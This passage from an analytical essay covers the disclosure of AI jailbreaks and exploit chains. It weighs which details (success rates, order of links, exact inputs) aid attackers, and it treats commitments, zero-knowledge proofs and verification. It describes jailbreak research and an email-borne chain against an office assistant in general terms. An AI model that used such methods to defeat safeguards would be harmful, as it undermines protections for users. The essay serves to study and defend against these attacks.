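Their stronger point is that the agreements cover too much. Knowing how many universal jailbreaks a company received last year, or the average time it took to repair them, would give attackers little help. These figures could embarrass the company, and they would help customers and officials judge whether the safeguards were improving. The security risk also can't explain why a researcher needs permission to discuss her work even in general terms after the repair.

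Confidentiality rules vary by type of flaw. Longpre and colleagues found that 9 of the 12 reporting systems they examined allow public disclosure, including security programmes run by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Bounties for weapons jailbreaks restrict disclosure much more tightly. Developers could justify this by the greater danger, which is a serious reason, but these jailbreaks are also the kind of finding that would embarrass them most, so either motive could explain the restrictions.

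Fear of lawsuits may also contribute, since a report could become evidence of negligence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's best evidence that companies worry about liability is OpenAI's support in April 2026 for SB 3444, a bill to limit liability for mass harm caused by advanced AI. OpenAI retreated after public criticism, while Anthropic had lobbied against the bill from the start. OpenAI's initial support shows that at least one developer wanted legal protection, but not that either company wrote its confidentiality terms for that purpose.

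If liability is part of the reason, it is a poor reason from the public's point of view. The risk of a lawsuit gives a company an incentive to fix dangerous flaws, and hiding the record weakens that incentive. But if companies expect every report to count against them in court, they may invite fewer reports, which would leave some flaws open longer.

The critics have interests too, since Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for many of the leading developers, and researchers generally benefit from being able to publish their discoveries. The critics' direct experience with developers is valuable but limited to the companies and people they dealt with. FAR.AI published its success rates and withheld the working combinations, which shows that researchers can share useful results without releasing everything.

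Section 1.7(a) of Executive Order 13526 also forbids officials from classifying information to conceal violations of law, inefficiency or administrative error, or to prevent embarrassment. People with authorised access can challenge a classification and appeal to a panel drawn from several agencies. Officials may still misuse secrecy, but they aren't supposed to be the only judges of whether it is necessary. By contrast, a researcher in one of the weapons bounties has to ask the company whose safeguards she defeated for permission to publish.

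## How can a chain be reported without giving the recipe?

A finder who wants to disclose only part of a chain has to decide which parts. Only some kinds of information in her report help a reader repeat the attack.

### What each detail gives away

| Information | What defenders gain | What attackers gain | What the public gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected systems | Which products to check or switch off | Where to look | Whether they use one of them |
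| Impact | How urgent the repair is | Whether the target is worth the effort | What they could lose |
| Success rate | A baseline for testing a repair | Whether to try again after a failure | How far to trust the safeguards |
| Fix status | Whether to update or take other precautions | Whether the chain still works | How quickly the company acted |
| Class of flaw | What to look for in similar products | A narrower search | A rough idea of the cause |
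| Order of links | Which link to break | A way to combine flaws they may already know | Very little |
| Exact inputs | A way to reproduce the attack and train filters | Most or all of the attack | Almost nothing |
| Working demonstration | A test to run before and after a repair | An attack that needs little skill | Proof, for the few who can run it |

A report can describe a chain's consequences by giving the affected systems, impact, success rate and fix status, while leaving out the exact inputs and the demonstration, which are the recipe. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) advises against publishing exact prompts, reusable templates, automation code or detailed attack configurations.

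Whether to publish the class of flaw and the order of the links is harder to judge, because their value to an attacker depends on the chain. The office assistant's chain is so simple that an outline reveals nearly all of it, while an outline of a jailbreak combination may reveal much less. Under FAR.AI's rules for combining its 67 techniques, someone who knows only that a jailbreak uses three of them still has about 18,000 possible sets to consider, and must also choose the wording for each technique.

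Information about a chain's consequences can also help attackers. A notice that a named product has an unfixed flaw gives them a reason to look for it, and a ranking of models by how often the attack succeeds shows them which are most vulnerable.

Developers often need more detail than reporting forms collect. Longpre and colleagues found that developers want to know the model, its version, how the reporter accessed it and the reporter's location, because the same model may behave differently in another product or country. Most of the forms the researchers examined have a field only for the model's name or leave the other details to an open text box.

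### One report in three versions

Suppose the office assistant's chain worked in 20 of the finder's 40 trials. The maker has since added a confirmation request, and the chain now works in 2 of 40. The other two flaws have not been fixed. The finder could divide her report like this.

| Information | Public version | Vendor version | Regulator version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected systems | The product's name | Version, model, settings and access route | The product's name and number of customers |
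| Impact | An outsider could take private files | The same, with records of the test thefts | The same, with the kinds of personal data at risk |
| Success rate | About half before the first repair, about 5% now | Results of all 80 trials, showing which link failed | 20 of 40 before and 2 of 40 after |
| Fix status | One repair made, others under way | What remains open | Dates of the report, each reply and each repair |
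| Class of flaw | Withheld until the other repairs | All three | All three |
| Order of links | Withheld until the other repairs | Complete | In outline |
| Exact inputs | Withheld | The email, with some variations kept back | Withheld |
| Working demonstration | Withheld | Included, using test accounts | A tester runs it in front of officials |

The regulator has to decide whether the company acted in time and should warn its customers. Officials don't need a copy of the email for that, and an extra copy could leak. If they doubt the finder, they can watch a demonstration of the attack.

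The finder withholds some variations of the email so that she can test the repair, because a vendor that has every working version could block only those and leave the weakness in place. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* recommends a stricter rule for its own tests, in which developers learn how their safeguards failed but don't receive the test prompts. That rule suits a benchmark, which must be reusable, but the maker of the office assistant needs at least one real example to find the fault.

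### What FAR.AI published

FAR.AI divided its 2026 jailbreak report similarly. The public version gives the number of universal jailbreaks for each model and domain, the cost of finding them, and the testing method. It describes types of technique but not the successful combinations. Two abridged transcripts show a harmful request and part of the model's answer but omit the jailbreak. The affected companies received unredacted transcripts privately.

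In their section on responsible disclosure, Timm and colleagues say they gave frontier companies an unredacted report before publication so that the companies could correct factual errors and improve their safeguards. Government bodies, AI safety institutes, frontier developers and established security researchers can request the unredacted report through a form that asks for their name, organisation and intended use. They don't explain there who counts as established, how long the companies had before publication, or whether the redacted material will ever become public.

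An outsider with only the public version can check the arithmetic and judge the method, but can't confirm that any of the jailbreaks worked. She also has to trust FAR.AI's own staff, who checked its automated scoring. Five members of its testing team, none of whom specialise in the weapons concerned, labelled 600 answers. A second person independently labelled a fifth of the answers, and the two sets of labels agreed well (a Cohen's kappa of 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce).

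The team then re-examined every answer on which the people and the automated evaluators disagreed, and calculated the published error rates from the revised labels. The relabelling was blind, which reduces bias. But the team didn't re-examine the answers on which both had agreed, so the relabelling could only raise the agreement rate, which ended at 89%.

The companies can check much more. FAR.AI reached the models through the companies' own interfaces, so they may be able to find the requests in their records and try them again. Google and SpaceXAI, whose models did badly, had the most reason to look for mistakes. Another laboratory could also build its own toolkit from the published description and see whether the models rank in the same order. If it did so before the models changed, that would test the main conclusion without anyone releasing a working combination.

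The public ranking helps attackers find weak models. Timm and colleagues come close to saying this when they warn that terrorists refused by one model could shop around for another. The added risk is probably small here, since an attacker with a similar toolkit could identify the weak models for a few hundred dollars.

### Proving that a report existed

A finder who withholds details can use a *cryptographic commitment* to prove that she had them on a certain date. This relies on a hash function, which turns a document of any length into a short string of characters. The same document always produces the same string, and changing one comma produces a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody has a practical way to recover the document from the string, or to find two documents that produce the same string.

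1. The finder writes the full report, and her computer generates a long random value.
2. She joins the two and calculates their hash.
3. She publishes the hash somewhere that reliably records the date, and keeps the report and the random value secret.
4. When the embargo ends, she publishes both.
5. Anyone can now calculate the hash again and compare it with the one she published.

The random value prevents an attacker from guessing the report. Suppose a short report names one of 500 products, one of 40 classes of flaw and one of 5 severity levels. A computer could hash all 100,000 possible reports in under a second and find the one that matches the published hash. If the finder adds a random 128-bit value, the attacker would also have to guess that value, which is impractical.

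A commitment proves the report existed by the date its hash appeared, which helps if someone else later claims the discovery or the vendor says it learned of the flaw independently. It doesn't prove the report is true or the flaw is severe. A dishonest finder could commit to ten contradictory reports and reveal only the one that turned out to be right, so readers should also ask how many hashes she published without revealing the reports behind them.

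### The unpatched findings from Claude Mythos Preview

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, more than 99% of the vulnerabilities it had found with the model were still unpatched. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) described some of them in general terms and published hashes of the underlying documents as commitments. The findings described this way included web browser exploit chains, one of which combined four vulnerabilities to escape two sandbox layers.

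Another finding concerned a virtual machine monitor, the software that separates customers' programs on a shared computer. They thought it safe to disclose that a malicious customer could write to memory outside its own area and that the model had failed to turn this into a working exploit, but they did not name the product.

Carlini and colleagues promised to replace each hash with the document behind it within 135 days of reporting the flaw. For a flaw reported on the day of the announcement, that would be August 20. The main limit of the method, as they acknowledged in a footnote, is that a hash proves nothing about the contents of the files, which "could be empty".

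Anthropic has since turned the idea into a public ledger, which had 7,349 entries on November 2, 2026. Before the maintainer knows about the flaw, an entry contains only the hash and a date. After sending the report, Anthropic adds the severity ratings and the date of discovery. It names the project and the class of flaw only when the disclosure period ends, and normally publishes the hashed document then too.

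Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) lists what goes into each hash, including the flaw's location, the steps to reproduce it and a second hash of the proof of concept. The list doesn't include a random value. The technical details are probably too long and specific for anyone to guess, but someone who obtained a leaked copy of the hashed document could use the ledger to confirm that it was genuine. Adding a random value to each hash's input and storing that value elsewhere would prevent this.

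The ledger's dates come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day it calculated or first listed the hash, so a sceptical outsider can rely only on the earliest independent copy of the page that shows the hash. The number of entries can also exceed the number of separate flaws. In November, Anthropic lowered three of its published totals, mainly because many of its reported findings duplicated others. The duplicate documents existed, as their hashes implied, but they described the same bugs. Anthropic keeps every hash in the ledger and marks the withdrawn ones, so it can't quietly drop its mistakes.

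### Proving that an exploit works without showing it

A *zero-knowledge proof* can establish more than a commitment because it convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing why. The finder of an exploit and the person checking it first agree on the exact program and on a result that should be impossible, such as an ordinary user gaining administrator access. The finder then runs the program on her secret input, and a tool converts the record of that run into a mathematical proof that some input produces the agreed result. The checker can verify the proof without learning the input.

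Baron, who managed a research programme on zero-knowledge proofs, explained the method to SC Media using a circuit that outputs one if an exploit works and zero if it doesn't. The finder proves that she has an input that produces a one, without revealing the input. *Cheesecloth* (Cuéllar, Harris and colleagues, 2023) presents this as a way to avoid choosing between publishing a flaw and telling only the vendor.

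DARPA (2021), the US military's research agency, ran the programme and described a demonstration on a smart lock. The security company Trail of Bits opened the lock by exploiting its MSP430 processor, and proved this without revealing how the exploit worked. In *Efficient Proofs of Software Exploitability for Real-world Processors*, Green, Hall-Andersen and colleagues (2023) applied the method to hacking exercises for the same processor. They contrast it with the easily faked videos that researchers often use to show that an exploit works.

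Green and colleagues' tool could prove 216 processor instructions per second, and the proof took up 119 kilobytes per instruction. This is manageable for small programs. Perez reports in *Zero-knowledge Proofs of Binary Exploitability* that the proof for a simple flaw that took 1,000 instructions to trigger needed 30 seconds and 85 megabytes, while proofs for more complex flaws that took 12,000 instructions needed about 6 minutes and 1.1 gigabytes. But an ordinary laptop can run a billion instructions in less than a second. At Green and colleagues' rate, proving that many would take about 54 days and fill 119 terabytes.

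Zero-knowledge proofs have become more efficient since the first demonstrations. Galois' *Advancing the State of the Art in Zero Knowledge Proofs* reports improvements of orders of magnitude in a programme that began with one test case taking 17 minutes in October 2020. Cuéllar and colleagues handle larger software partly by revealing some information about which sections of the program ran. The proof then takes less computation, but the information revealed could also show attackers where to look.

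Green and colleagues warn that a valid proof can still mislead, because a finder who chooses the wrong statement may prove something meaningless, and the software that checks the proof may have its own flaws. In March 2026, Google researchers published a zero-knowledge proof that they had found a way to reduce the resources a future quantum computer would need to break the encryption used by many cryptocurrencies. Google Research's *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* explains that unsupported claims about such attacks could damage confidence, so the team wanted to support its estimate without sharing the method.

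The following month, Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) described how the company exploited flaws in Google's code to forge a proof that appeared to beat Google's result. According to the forged proof, the method used none of the most demanding type of operation, but it actually used almost 6 million. Google corrected the code, and its scientific claim was unaffected. Trail of Bits concludes that these proofs still require trust, but in compilers, proof systems and cryptographers rather than in scientific experts.

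Google's secret didn't last long either. Gidney (2026) reports in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* that a researcher in France matched the result about two months later by combining ideas from the team's earlier papers. Gidney, who had found the original improvement, now favours open publication. He argues that announcing a secret attracts people to the problem, makes the solution easier to find because they know it exists, and lets criminals know whom to threaten for it.

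These objections are weaker for exploit chains, because a chain in ordinary software has to stay secret only until users have installed a fix. Two months would have been enough under a 30-day deadline, but not under a 90-day one.

### Why the proofs don't suit hosted models

Proofs of exploits work best when everyone can run the same program under the same rules. *Constraint-Level Design of zkEVMs* (2025) gives the example of programs on a blockchain, where a valid proof guarantees that the same steps would work on the real system.

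An outsider who jailbreaks Claude or GPT doesn't have the model, so she can't produce the record of its calculations that a proof requires. The developer could help, but then she would depend on the company whose safeguards she had defeated. The company can also change the model or its filters at any time, and a proof about one version would establish nothing about the next. The amount of computation is another obstacle, because a large model does billions of calculations for every word it writes.

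Success is also hard to define. A program can check whether a user gained administrator access, but whether an answer gives real help with a weapon is a matter of judgment. FAR.AI's automated evaluators missed almost a quarter of the successful jailbreaks in its validation sample, and a proof based on evaluators like these would inherit their mistakes.

Models' answers also vary from one attempt to the next. Green and colleagues discuss a similar problem with software defences that rely on chance, where someone with enough computing power can keep trying until an attack works and then prove only that success. A jailbreak that works 1% of the time has an over 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 500 attempts. A valid proof of that one success would make an unreliable jailbreak look dangerous.

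A trusted evaluator can measure the success rate more simply. The finder commits to her jailbreak by publishing a hash, and the evaluator then chooses 20 harmful requests at random and tries the jailbreak on them. Suppose the jailbreak passes if at least 12 requests succeed. One that works 75% of the time would pass about 96% of the time, and one that works 25% of the time would pass less than one time in a thousand. The finder can't adapt the jailbreak to the requests, because she committed to it before the evaluator chose them. But the evaluator has to see the jailbreak, so this method relies on trust in a person or an institution instead of on mathematics.

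### Who should see the rest?

Having an outside assessor, such as CAISI, verify a chain requires the fewest copies of it. Companies can also hire verifiers. Anthropic pays six security firms to reproduce its models' findings, and they confirmed 94.2% of the 6,376 that they had reviewed by November 2. That figure includes flaws that were already known and some that the maintainers don't intend to fix, so it doesn't measure how many of the findings mattered.

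Severity is harder to verify. In an earlier sample of 198 reports, Carlini and colleagues found that outside experts gave exactly the same rating as Claude 89% of the time. This is encouraging, but if the experts saw Claude's rating first, it may have influenced them.

Verification fails when the verifier can't keep up or isn't really independent. The firms had reviewed about one in six of the 37,966 possible findings produced by Anthropic's models. Anthropic sent another 3,225 findings directly to maintainers without the same check. The firms also work for Anthropic, whose claims they are checking. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* recommends securely preserving the test settings, outputs, scores and attack materials so that an authorised auditor can later examine the evidence instead of accepting the developer's word.

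Controlled access lets more people examine the withheld details. Reviewers can then disagree in public, which makes it harder for one mistaken or friendly verifier to settle the matter. FAR.AI offers its unredacted report this way, and developers have done something similar with whole models. According to Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026), Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to roughly 50 organisations, including Microsoft and Apple. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI planned to release a comparable model to a small set of companies through its Trusted Access for Cyber programme.

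Controlled access can fail through a leak, which becomes more likely with every person admitted. It can also exclude people who should have access. Whoever holds the chain could approve sympathetic reviewers and reject critics, or admit large companies and overlook the volunteers who maintain an affected program. Asking applicants about their intended use does little by itself to prevent misuse, since a criminal can lie.

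Delayed publication eventually lets everyone check the claim. Trail of Bits recommends publishing the technical details about 30 days after a timely patch, so that users can install the patch first. The company argues that a zero-knowledge proof can show why a patch is urgent but can't replace later disclosure, because defenders learn from the details.

A delay fails if attackers find the chain before the publication date, or if the chain still works on that date. It can also turn into permanent secrecy if the finder or the vendor keeps postponing publication. Publishing a hash of the document and a deadline at the start makes this harder to hide, because anyone can see that the deadline has passed and the document is still missing.
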